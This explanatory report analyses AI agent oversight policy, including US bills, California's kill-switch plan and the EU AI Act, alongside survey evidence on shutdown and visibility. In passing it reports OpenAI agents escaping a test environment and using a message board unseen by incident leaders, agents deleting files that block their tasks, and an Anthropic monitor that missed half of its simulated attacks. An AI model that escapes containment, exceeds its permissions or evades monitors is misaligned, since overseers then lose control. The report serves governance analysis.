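The bill would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for organisations that have agents on their systems. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) lists four subjects: keeping a continuous inventory of every agent, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring agents in real time, and being able to revoke an agent's access at any time. These closely match the weaknesses organisations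 report in surveys.

Only federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The standards would be guidance for other companies, and the release mentions no fines. The bill could still influence private companies, because a vendor that changes its product to win federal contracts may well sell the same version to everyone.

A requirement to inventory "every" agent is hard to meet. A scan like Canale and Soulis's would miss short-lived and cloud-based agents, so an agency that relied on one could not truthfully claim that its list was complete. Verified identities would help with agents that vendors supply openly, but probably not with a script that an employee wrote without telling anyone.

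The surveys only partly support the sponsors' claim that most organisations have no reliable way of knowing how many unauthorised agents they have. About a quarter of respondents reported such a gap in EY's survey, and about half did in Okta's, which set a stricter standard.

Some of the bill's supporters have a commercial interest, as most of the survey sponsors do. These supporters include the security company Palo Alto Networks, the domain seller GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sells software for managing the internet's domain name system (DNS). In the release, Infoblox praises the bill for promoting DNS-based ways of finding agents.

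### California's plan for a state shutdown power

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the order asked for recommendations on a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation regularly checking that it works. The order did not require anyone to build one. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that two years earlier, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to have a kill switch.

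Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations, released in November, that companies develop independently verified procedures for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and that the state would use its own power if a company refused to act.

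Requiring a demonstration would improve on the federal bill, under which companies must have a shutdown capability but need not prove it works before an emergency. Few organisations in ISACA's poll regularly tested their process for stopping AI, and a developer's shutdown switch could also fail if it is untested.

California could also act sooner than the federal government, because the federal bill lets DHS issue an order only after an incident has occurred. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that California's officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order, but would have to obey it until the court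 did so.

Bureau of AI objects that the public summaries of the California plan and the SAFE AI Act do not specify what evidence would justify a shutdown. The California wording that UA.News reports is more specific than "emergency", but officials would still have to decide under pressure what counts as "compelling". OpenAI's staff had the same difficulty on 27 June, when they let a hacking test continue despite an alarm.

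The California plan also goes further on visibility. Independent evaluators would test models during training, development and use, and would give the state their full findings. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the current 15 days. Regulators would see more of what developers are doing, but the measures would not help a retailer find its own agents.

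The recommendations are not binding, and California has no such shutdown power now. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January, and Bureau of AI reports that he intends to work with legislators on the plan.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to its use. Among the systems it permits, the strictest rules apply to "high-risk" ones, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and the safety components of some products. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while the retailer's refund agent probably would not. Many of the systems companies describe in surveys are therefore outside these rules.

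For high-risk systems, the Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider has to design the system so that a person can oversee it. The person must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, override its output and halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. An off switch alone does not ensure a safe state, because an agent that halts halfway through a payroll run could leave some staff paid and others not, with no record of where it stopped.

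Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 26 then sets out the deployer's part:

- give the job of oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- suspend use, and tell the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights

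The person who can stop the system is therefore also supposed to monitor it. None of the US proposals combines these two roles for private deployers in this way. The federal kill switch bill leaves deployers out, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would give most companies only guidance.

Many companies would find the European duties hard to meet today. Few organisations in Gravitee's October survey could fully reconstruct what an agent had done a month earlier, and the Act requires companies to keep logs for six months. Keeping logs is easier than reconstructing events from them, but logs are of little use to an investigator who cannot follow them. Some deployers may also struggle to name an overseer with the authority to stop a system, given the uncertainty about responsibility in ISACA's poll.

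The Act does not specify how quickly the overseer must be able to stop a system. It also does not require private deployers to keep an inventory of all their AI. If a manager uses an unapproved tool to rank job applicants, the company will not have assigned anyone to oversee it.

EU legislators have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. From those dates, a deployer that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

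### The United Kingdom

The UK has so far relied on advice. An attempt to add a kill switch provision to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill failed. The National Cyber Security Centre's guidance of August 2026 advises organisations that use agents to make sure they can restrict an agent's network access and cut its link to the model. Unlike the US kill switch bill, the guidance gives practical help to a company with one faulty agent, but it is not legally binding.

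For each legal measure, the table shows who would have to be able to stop an AI system and who would have to be able to see what it does.

| Measure | Who must be able to stop it | Who must be able to see it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies that sell access to the most expensive models | Nobody, but companies must report incidents they know about | In committee at the end of August 2026 |
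| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors | Federal agencies and contractors | Introduced in September 2026 |
| California's recommendations | Developers of large systems, on the state's order if necessary | Independent evaluators, who report to the state | Not binding |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The deployer's overseer, using controls that the provider builds in | The deployer's overseer | Applies from December 2027 and August 2028 |

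### What a developer's shutdown would do for a deployer

Suppose the retailer's agent is paying wrong refunds when the developer shuts down the model behind it. The agent stops issuing new refunds, but those it has already sent still go through. If the retailer has set up another developer's model as a backup, the agent may switch to it and keep following the same faulty instructions.

The retailer could not count on such a shutdown anyway. Wrong refunds at one company are far below the level of harm that the US proposals are meant to address, and neither the developer nor the government is likely to notice them. The federal bill also requires the power to suspend a single account, which would suit this case better, but it gives customers no right to demand a suspension. The retailer can achieve much the same by cancelling the key that connects its agent to the model, if it knows which key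 that is.

A developer's shutdown is more useful when the fault is in the model itself. If an update made thousands of companies' agents ignore their spending limits, no deployer could repair the model, and many would be slow to notice. The developer could stop all the agents at once, including any missing from their deployers' inventories.

A less drastic order could cause a different problem. Under the federal bill, DHS could require developers to be able to switch services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The retailer's agent might then keep running on a version the retailer had never tested with its refund policy, and start making new mistakes. The bill would require the developer to notify users of an emergency order where practicable, but the retailer would still have to find out which of its agents used the model and check each one.

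## Why support for shutdown and visibility do not match

In TrendAI's survey, about 40% of managers supported kill switches and 31% reported poor observability. A company needs visibility to use a switch well. A retailer that can't tell which agent is issuing wrong refunds can only turn off all of them, so it seems odd to ask for a switch before visibility. At least seven explanations are possible, and several may be true at once.

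### Comparing a wish with a capability

TrendAI's 40% is the share of managers who want a control, while its 31% is probably the share who lack one. Most of the mismatch disappears when surveys measure either demand for both controls or access to both. Splunk found that 87% of respondents called AI monitoring a priority, and leaders in IBM's survey of Europe, the Middle East and Africa named real-time monitoring about as often as an immediate halt. In Kiteworks' 2025 survey, more companies could monitor their AI than had a kill switch. Managers seem to want both visibility and a kill switch, and many have neither.

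The choice of visibility figure also matters. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty* reports that only 9% of 1,000 senior executives surveyed between February and April 2026 said they had an "excellent understanding" of their dependencies on AI vendors, models and infrastructure. In a press release, IBM (2026) described the other 91% as "not fully understanding" these dependencies, and the website Rallies then reported that 91% "lack visibility" into them. The 91% would include any executives whose understanding was good but not excellent.

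This rewording can make the mismatch look far larger. With TrendAI's own figures, the share of managers who both want a switch and lack observability is between 0 and 31%. Replacing the 31% with IBM's 91% would raise that range to between 31% and 40%, so at least three-quarters of the managers who want a switch would appear to lack observability. This calculation would be invalid because IBM asked different people about something else, but a reader who sees the two figures side by side could easily draw the same conclusion.

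Wording can't explain the whole mismatch, because auditors in Ontario and at the US Department of Agriculture found real gaps in what the organisations they audited knew or recorded about their AI.

### Wanting a switch because nobody can watch everything

The two survey answers may also be consistent. A manager who knows that some errors will go unnoticed has good reason to want a quick way to stop an agent once a customer complains.

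The number of agents makes this plausible. *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026) surveyed 2,000 technology chiefs, whose organisations expected to run an average of 1,661 agents by 2027. IBM says each agent can make hundreds or thousands of decisions a day. At 100 each, that is about 166,000 decisions a day. An employee checking one a minute could check 480 in eight hours, so the company would need about 346 people to check them all. The forecast is rough. IBM describes 1,661 as a 38% increase on the current number but reports regional growth of 60% to 87%, and the overall figure should fall within that range.

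Organisations with a shutdown switch still need visibility, which weakens this explanation. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga says the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did. TrendAI's results for Singapore and the Philippines also do not fit the explanation, because support for shutdown was lower where visibility was worse.

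### Supporting a switch costs nothing

Managers can support a kill switch in a survey without paying for one, but monitoring takes money and staff time every day. In Rubrik's survey, 81% of respondents said that checking their agents by hand took more time than the agents were supposed to save. Some managers may therefore support a switch but put off monitoring.

But respondents can also call monitoring a priority without committing to anything, and most of Splunk's did. This probably inflates support for both shutdown and monitoring, which would help explain why companies have less of each than their managers say they want. It does little to explain why managers would want one more than the other.

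Companies also seem willing to spend on oversight. In August 2026, the technology publication VentureBeat asked 140 readers and panel members which of their investments in AI reliability would grow most over the next year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 30% chose human review, 26% chose tools for observing live systems, and 11% expected no budget increase. The reported answers did not include a kill switch, so the results do not show whether respondents would pay for one first.

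A shutdown switch works only if the company gives each agent its own identity, keeps a list of the agent's credentials and rehearses the shutdown. Much of this work would also improve visibility.

### AI that business units adopt by themselves

The remaining explanations are about why visibility is poor. They account for the demand for an emergency shutdown switch only if managers know about the blind spots and want protection against them.

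One cause is that business units adopt AI without going through the IT department. More than two-thirds of the technology chiefs surveyed by the IBM Institute for Business Value said this happens, and 70% said teams deploy technology faster than IT can track it. IBM's *Do you control your AI—or just think you do?* reports that only 18% of executives keep an up-to-date inventory of their AI systems. In Cequence's survey, 53% had a reliable inventory of agents, but a list of every AI system is harder to maintain.

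These separate decisions also leave many companies with several AI vendors. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports that 69% of executives in IBM's study of dependencies attributed their mix of vendors to independent choices by business units, though 73% described the mix as intentional. Perhaps each purchase was intentional but nobody planned the combination.

Technology chiefs have a reason to blame other departments, and they must know about at least some of the bypassing to report it. Central approval does not guarantee visibility either. Ontario's government approved AI projects without deciding how to track them afterwards.

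### AI inside bought software

When a retailer rents a customer service agent, the vendor may hold the only complete record of what the agent did and why it was able to do it, so the retailer may see the refunds but not the steps that led to them. The product can also change after the purchase. The IBM Institute for Business Value notes that a model's behaviour can change without a formal release, and that vendors can update safety controls with little notice.

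IBM's figures are weak evidence for this explanation. The executives rated how well they knew their dependencies, such as which vendors and models they rely on, and a company can know these without access to a vendor's logs. They also reported an average of six AI disruptions in two years, with vendor services as the leading cause, but an outage is easy to notice. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, companies found unknown agents more often in their own automation and scripts than in bought software. Those companies could in principle have kept complete records of the agents in their own scripts.

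Reliance on a vendor should also make managers more cautious about a shutdown switch. In IBM's study, 71% of executives said it would be difficult to change their main AI vendor or model, and 81% said a seven-day outage at that vendor would have severe or critical effects. It may also be unclear who can order a shutdown. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should have that authority when AI is part of a company's software.

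### Responsibility split between departments

Someone has to be responsible for monitoring every day, but for a shutdown switch only in an emergency. If several departments share an agent, each may assume that another is watching it. Something like this happened at OpenAI, where other staff had seen the agents' message board but the leaders of incident response did not know about it.

Two-thirds of the technology chiefs in IBM's survey said they were accountable for the results of systems they did not fully control, which IBM (2026) calls a "growing AI control gap". This gap may be less alarming than it sounds, because senior executives usually answer for things that other people run. For example, a finance chief is accountable for a company's spending but does not control every purchase.

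IBM itself recommends dividing the work further. Platform teams would provide the logs and technical controls, risk staff would set the limits, business teams would answer for results, and incident responders would maintain the shutdown procedure. This can work if every part has an owner. ISACA's finding that 20% of respondents did not know who would be responsible for serious harm is therefore better evidence for this explanation than IBM's two-thirds figure.

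### Pressure to deploy

Companies that fear falling behind may deploy agents first and add monitoring later. In IBM's survey, 80% of technology chiefs had a mandate from the chief executive to transform the business, 77% said AI adoption was outpacing governance, and only 11% felt completely prepared for the number of agents they expected within a year. Similarly, TrendAI found that 67% of managers had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns.

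However, competition can't be the whole cause, because public bodies have few competitors and still have poor visibility over their AI systems. Government organisations had the weakest traceability in Gravitee's October survey. The Department of Agriculture's inspectors blamed a decision to put AI adoption ahead of controls, so the pressure to deploy may come from within the organisation.

IBM also disputes that controls slow companies down. It reports that organisations with controls built into their systems run 16 times as many agents as those that rely on manual checks, and spend a quarter as large a share of their AI budget on them. IBM sells governance software and acknowledges that its results do not prove causation. A company with thousands of agents may have automated its controls because manual checks were no longer possible.

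None of the surveys tests the seven explanations directly. The table gives a finding that would count strongly against each one.

| Explanation | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Wording and mismatched totals | Asked equally strict questions about both controls, many managers want a switch but not monitoring |
| Nobody can watch everything | Companies that monitor nearly all their agents want a switch as much as similar companies that monitor few |
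| Support costs nothing | Support for a switch stays the same when managers must give up other spending to pay for it |
| Adoption without approval | Companies that route all AI through IT find as many unknown agents as other companies |
| Bought software | Companies can reconstruct the actions of bought agents as easily as those of their own |
| Split responsibility | Companies monitor agents with a single named owner no better than the rest |
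| Pressure to deploy | Companies with no deadline to meet monitor their new agents no better than those in a hurry |

### Whether a kill switch is the right thing to want

Some critics think managers are asking for the wrong control. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), compares a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, a last resort for drivers who rely first on good steering and ordinary brakes. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* reports that he wants agents to have at most the permissions of the person using them, and often far fewer. Unlike a kill switch, such limits work before anyone notices a fault.

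The security company Check Point makes a narrower argument, according to the Finnish technology publication ETN. If an attacker takes over an agent, Check Point says software should stop it immediately and automatically, because people are too slow. But it considers it much more common for an agent to pursue its own task too persistently, for example by deleting files that are in its way. Shutting down that agent also ends its useful work, and may leave a customer's request or a software migration half finished. If security tools interrupt work too often, employees may look for ways around them.

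For stubborn agents, Check Point proposes "agentic steering". Software compares each planned action with the agent's original task, allows it if it is safe, and otherwise blocks it and suggests a safer way to continue. In Check Point's own laboratory tests, which did not involve a commercial product, this prevented attacks about as well as simply blocking dangerous actions, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no security. Steering would probably not help the retailer much, because a wrong refund looks like part of the agent's task unless the software also knows the refund policy.

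#### The cost of stopping too much

The objection about lost work is strongest when a shutdown covers a whole model. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes how, in 2026, the US government used export rules to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Claude Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate American users from the rest, so it disabled the models for everyone, and British customers lost access without warning.

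Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that companies' workflows could fail overnight in such a shutdown. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

A deployer can avoid most of this damage by stopping only one agent, and several vendors now sell products that do this. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) describes one that revokes a single agent's access while the others keep running, and lets staff reverse the decision. JetStream's software first maps each agent's permissions, who started it and which employee is accountable for it. A customer therefore has to build much of the visibility it lacks before it can shut down agents selectively.

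#### Why advocates want a last resort

The main argument for a kill switch is that other controls fail. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) cites the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment and incidents at Anthropic. OpenAI had designed that environment to contain the agents, which is the kind of engineering Garman recommends, although the company had turned off some other safeguards.

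Monitoring also fails. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the automated monitoring of its Claude Opus 4.6 model with 40 simulated attacks, each run 10 times. The monitor always caught 8 of the attacks, sometimes caught 12, and never caught the other 20. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

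This evidence supports a shutdown switch as a last resort less strongly than it first appears to. A switch is useful against the 12 attacks that the monitor sometimes catches, but no one would press it for the 20 that the monitor never catches unless the damage became visible in some other way. Only limits on what the agent can do would help against those 20.

IBM's survey suggests that deployers need to stop agents fairly often. The technology chiefs it surveyed reported an average of 54 agent incidents in the past year, of which 17%, or about nine per organisation, were severe and took more than four hours to contain. A faster shutdown switch might have shortened some of these, but IBM does not separate the time spent diagnosing the fault from the time spent stopping the agent.

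Other industries treat emergency shutdown as a normal precaution. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when hazardous conditions arise. Detection is part of the shutdown system there. A button that relies on someone noticing the fault is a much weaker safeguard, which is a good reason not to treat visibility and shutdown as alternatives.

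#### Whether the switch would work

Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping an AI system at a single site can be trivially easy. Staff can cut the power or block the internet connection. Stopping an agent that can move is much harder. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says in the same article that an agent's controlling software can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code, can run on several computers, and can switch to another company's model if it loses its connection to the first.

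Cutting the power may also be slower than it sounds. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US authorities could not cut power both quickly and legally. Authorities would first have to locate the computers, and backup generators might keep them running. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it.

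Organisations can respond by testing shutdown before they give an agent any access. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which staff order agents to stop, then check that they have lost access and stopped acting. The drill should include agents working together, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. A retailer could run a drill in an afternoon and would probably learn more about its shutdown switch than it would from a survey.

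#### Who sells what

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes a government mandate. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that developers might do only the legal minimum, which would create a "false baseline of safety". Guccione sees value in a baseline that every developer has to meet. A minimum does harm only if companies would otherwise have done more. ISACA found that few organisations regularly test a shutdown process, but most of the organisations it covered are deployers, and the developers Thierer has in mind may already do better.

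Both sides have commercial interests. AWS rents out the computers and tools that companies use to build agents. TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026) notes that Garman published his argument days before AWS's annual conference, while urging customers to deploy AI boldly. Check Point sells security software and Mitiga sells threat detection. On the other side, JetStream, CrowdStrike and Salesforce's MuleSoft sell kill switches. Thierer and the Georgetown researchers sell no competing product.

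The dispute is mainly about what a company should pay for first. Garman and Check Point both accept a switch as a last resort, and CrowdStrike sells its switch as part of a product that also monitors agents. For the retailer, tight limits on refunds would usually come first, because they reduce the loss whether or not anyone is watching.

### Letting agents do less without approval

Companies can also respond by leaving decisions to people. VentureBeat asked organisations that deploy autonomous agents whether they let the agents make changes without human review to production systems, the live systems that customers and staff rely on. The share that already allowed some changes based on automated tests alone, or were building systems to allow this within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August.

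The 56% combines the 32% that already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% that were working towards it. Plumb reports that the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%, so the fall seems to reflect a preference for review rather than indecision.

The size of the fall is less certain, because VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of volunteers in July and August. About 118 of the 140 people in the August group worked at organisations with autonomous agents. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. This difference does not explain the fall, because support also dropped among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. But the share of respondents using OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same period. It is unlikely that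 so many companies adopted a new tool that quickly, which suggests that the two groups also differed in other ways.

OpenAI's disclosure in late July may have made some companies more cautious, though VentureBeat did not establish a cause. Respondents also had their own reasons for caution. Of those whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests in the past year and then failed in front of customers.

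Human approval can prevent harm that happens all at once, but it takes staff time and works only while the reviewers pay attention. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, compares reviewers to hospital nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but less readily after weeks of false ones. An employee who has approved 500 correct refunds in a row may well approve an incorrect one.
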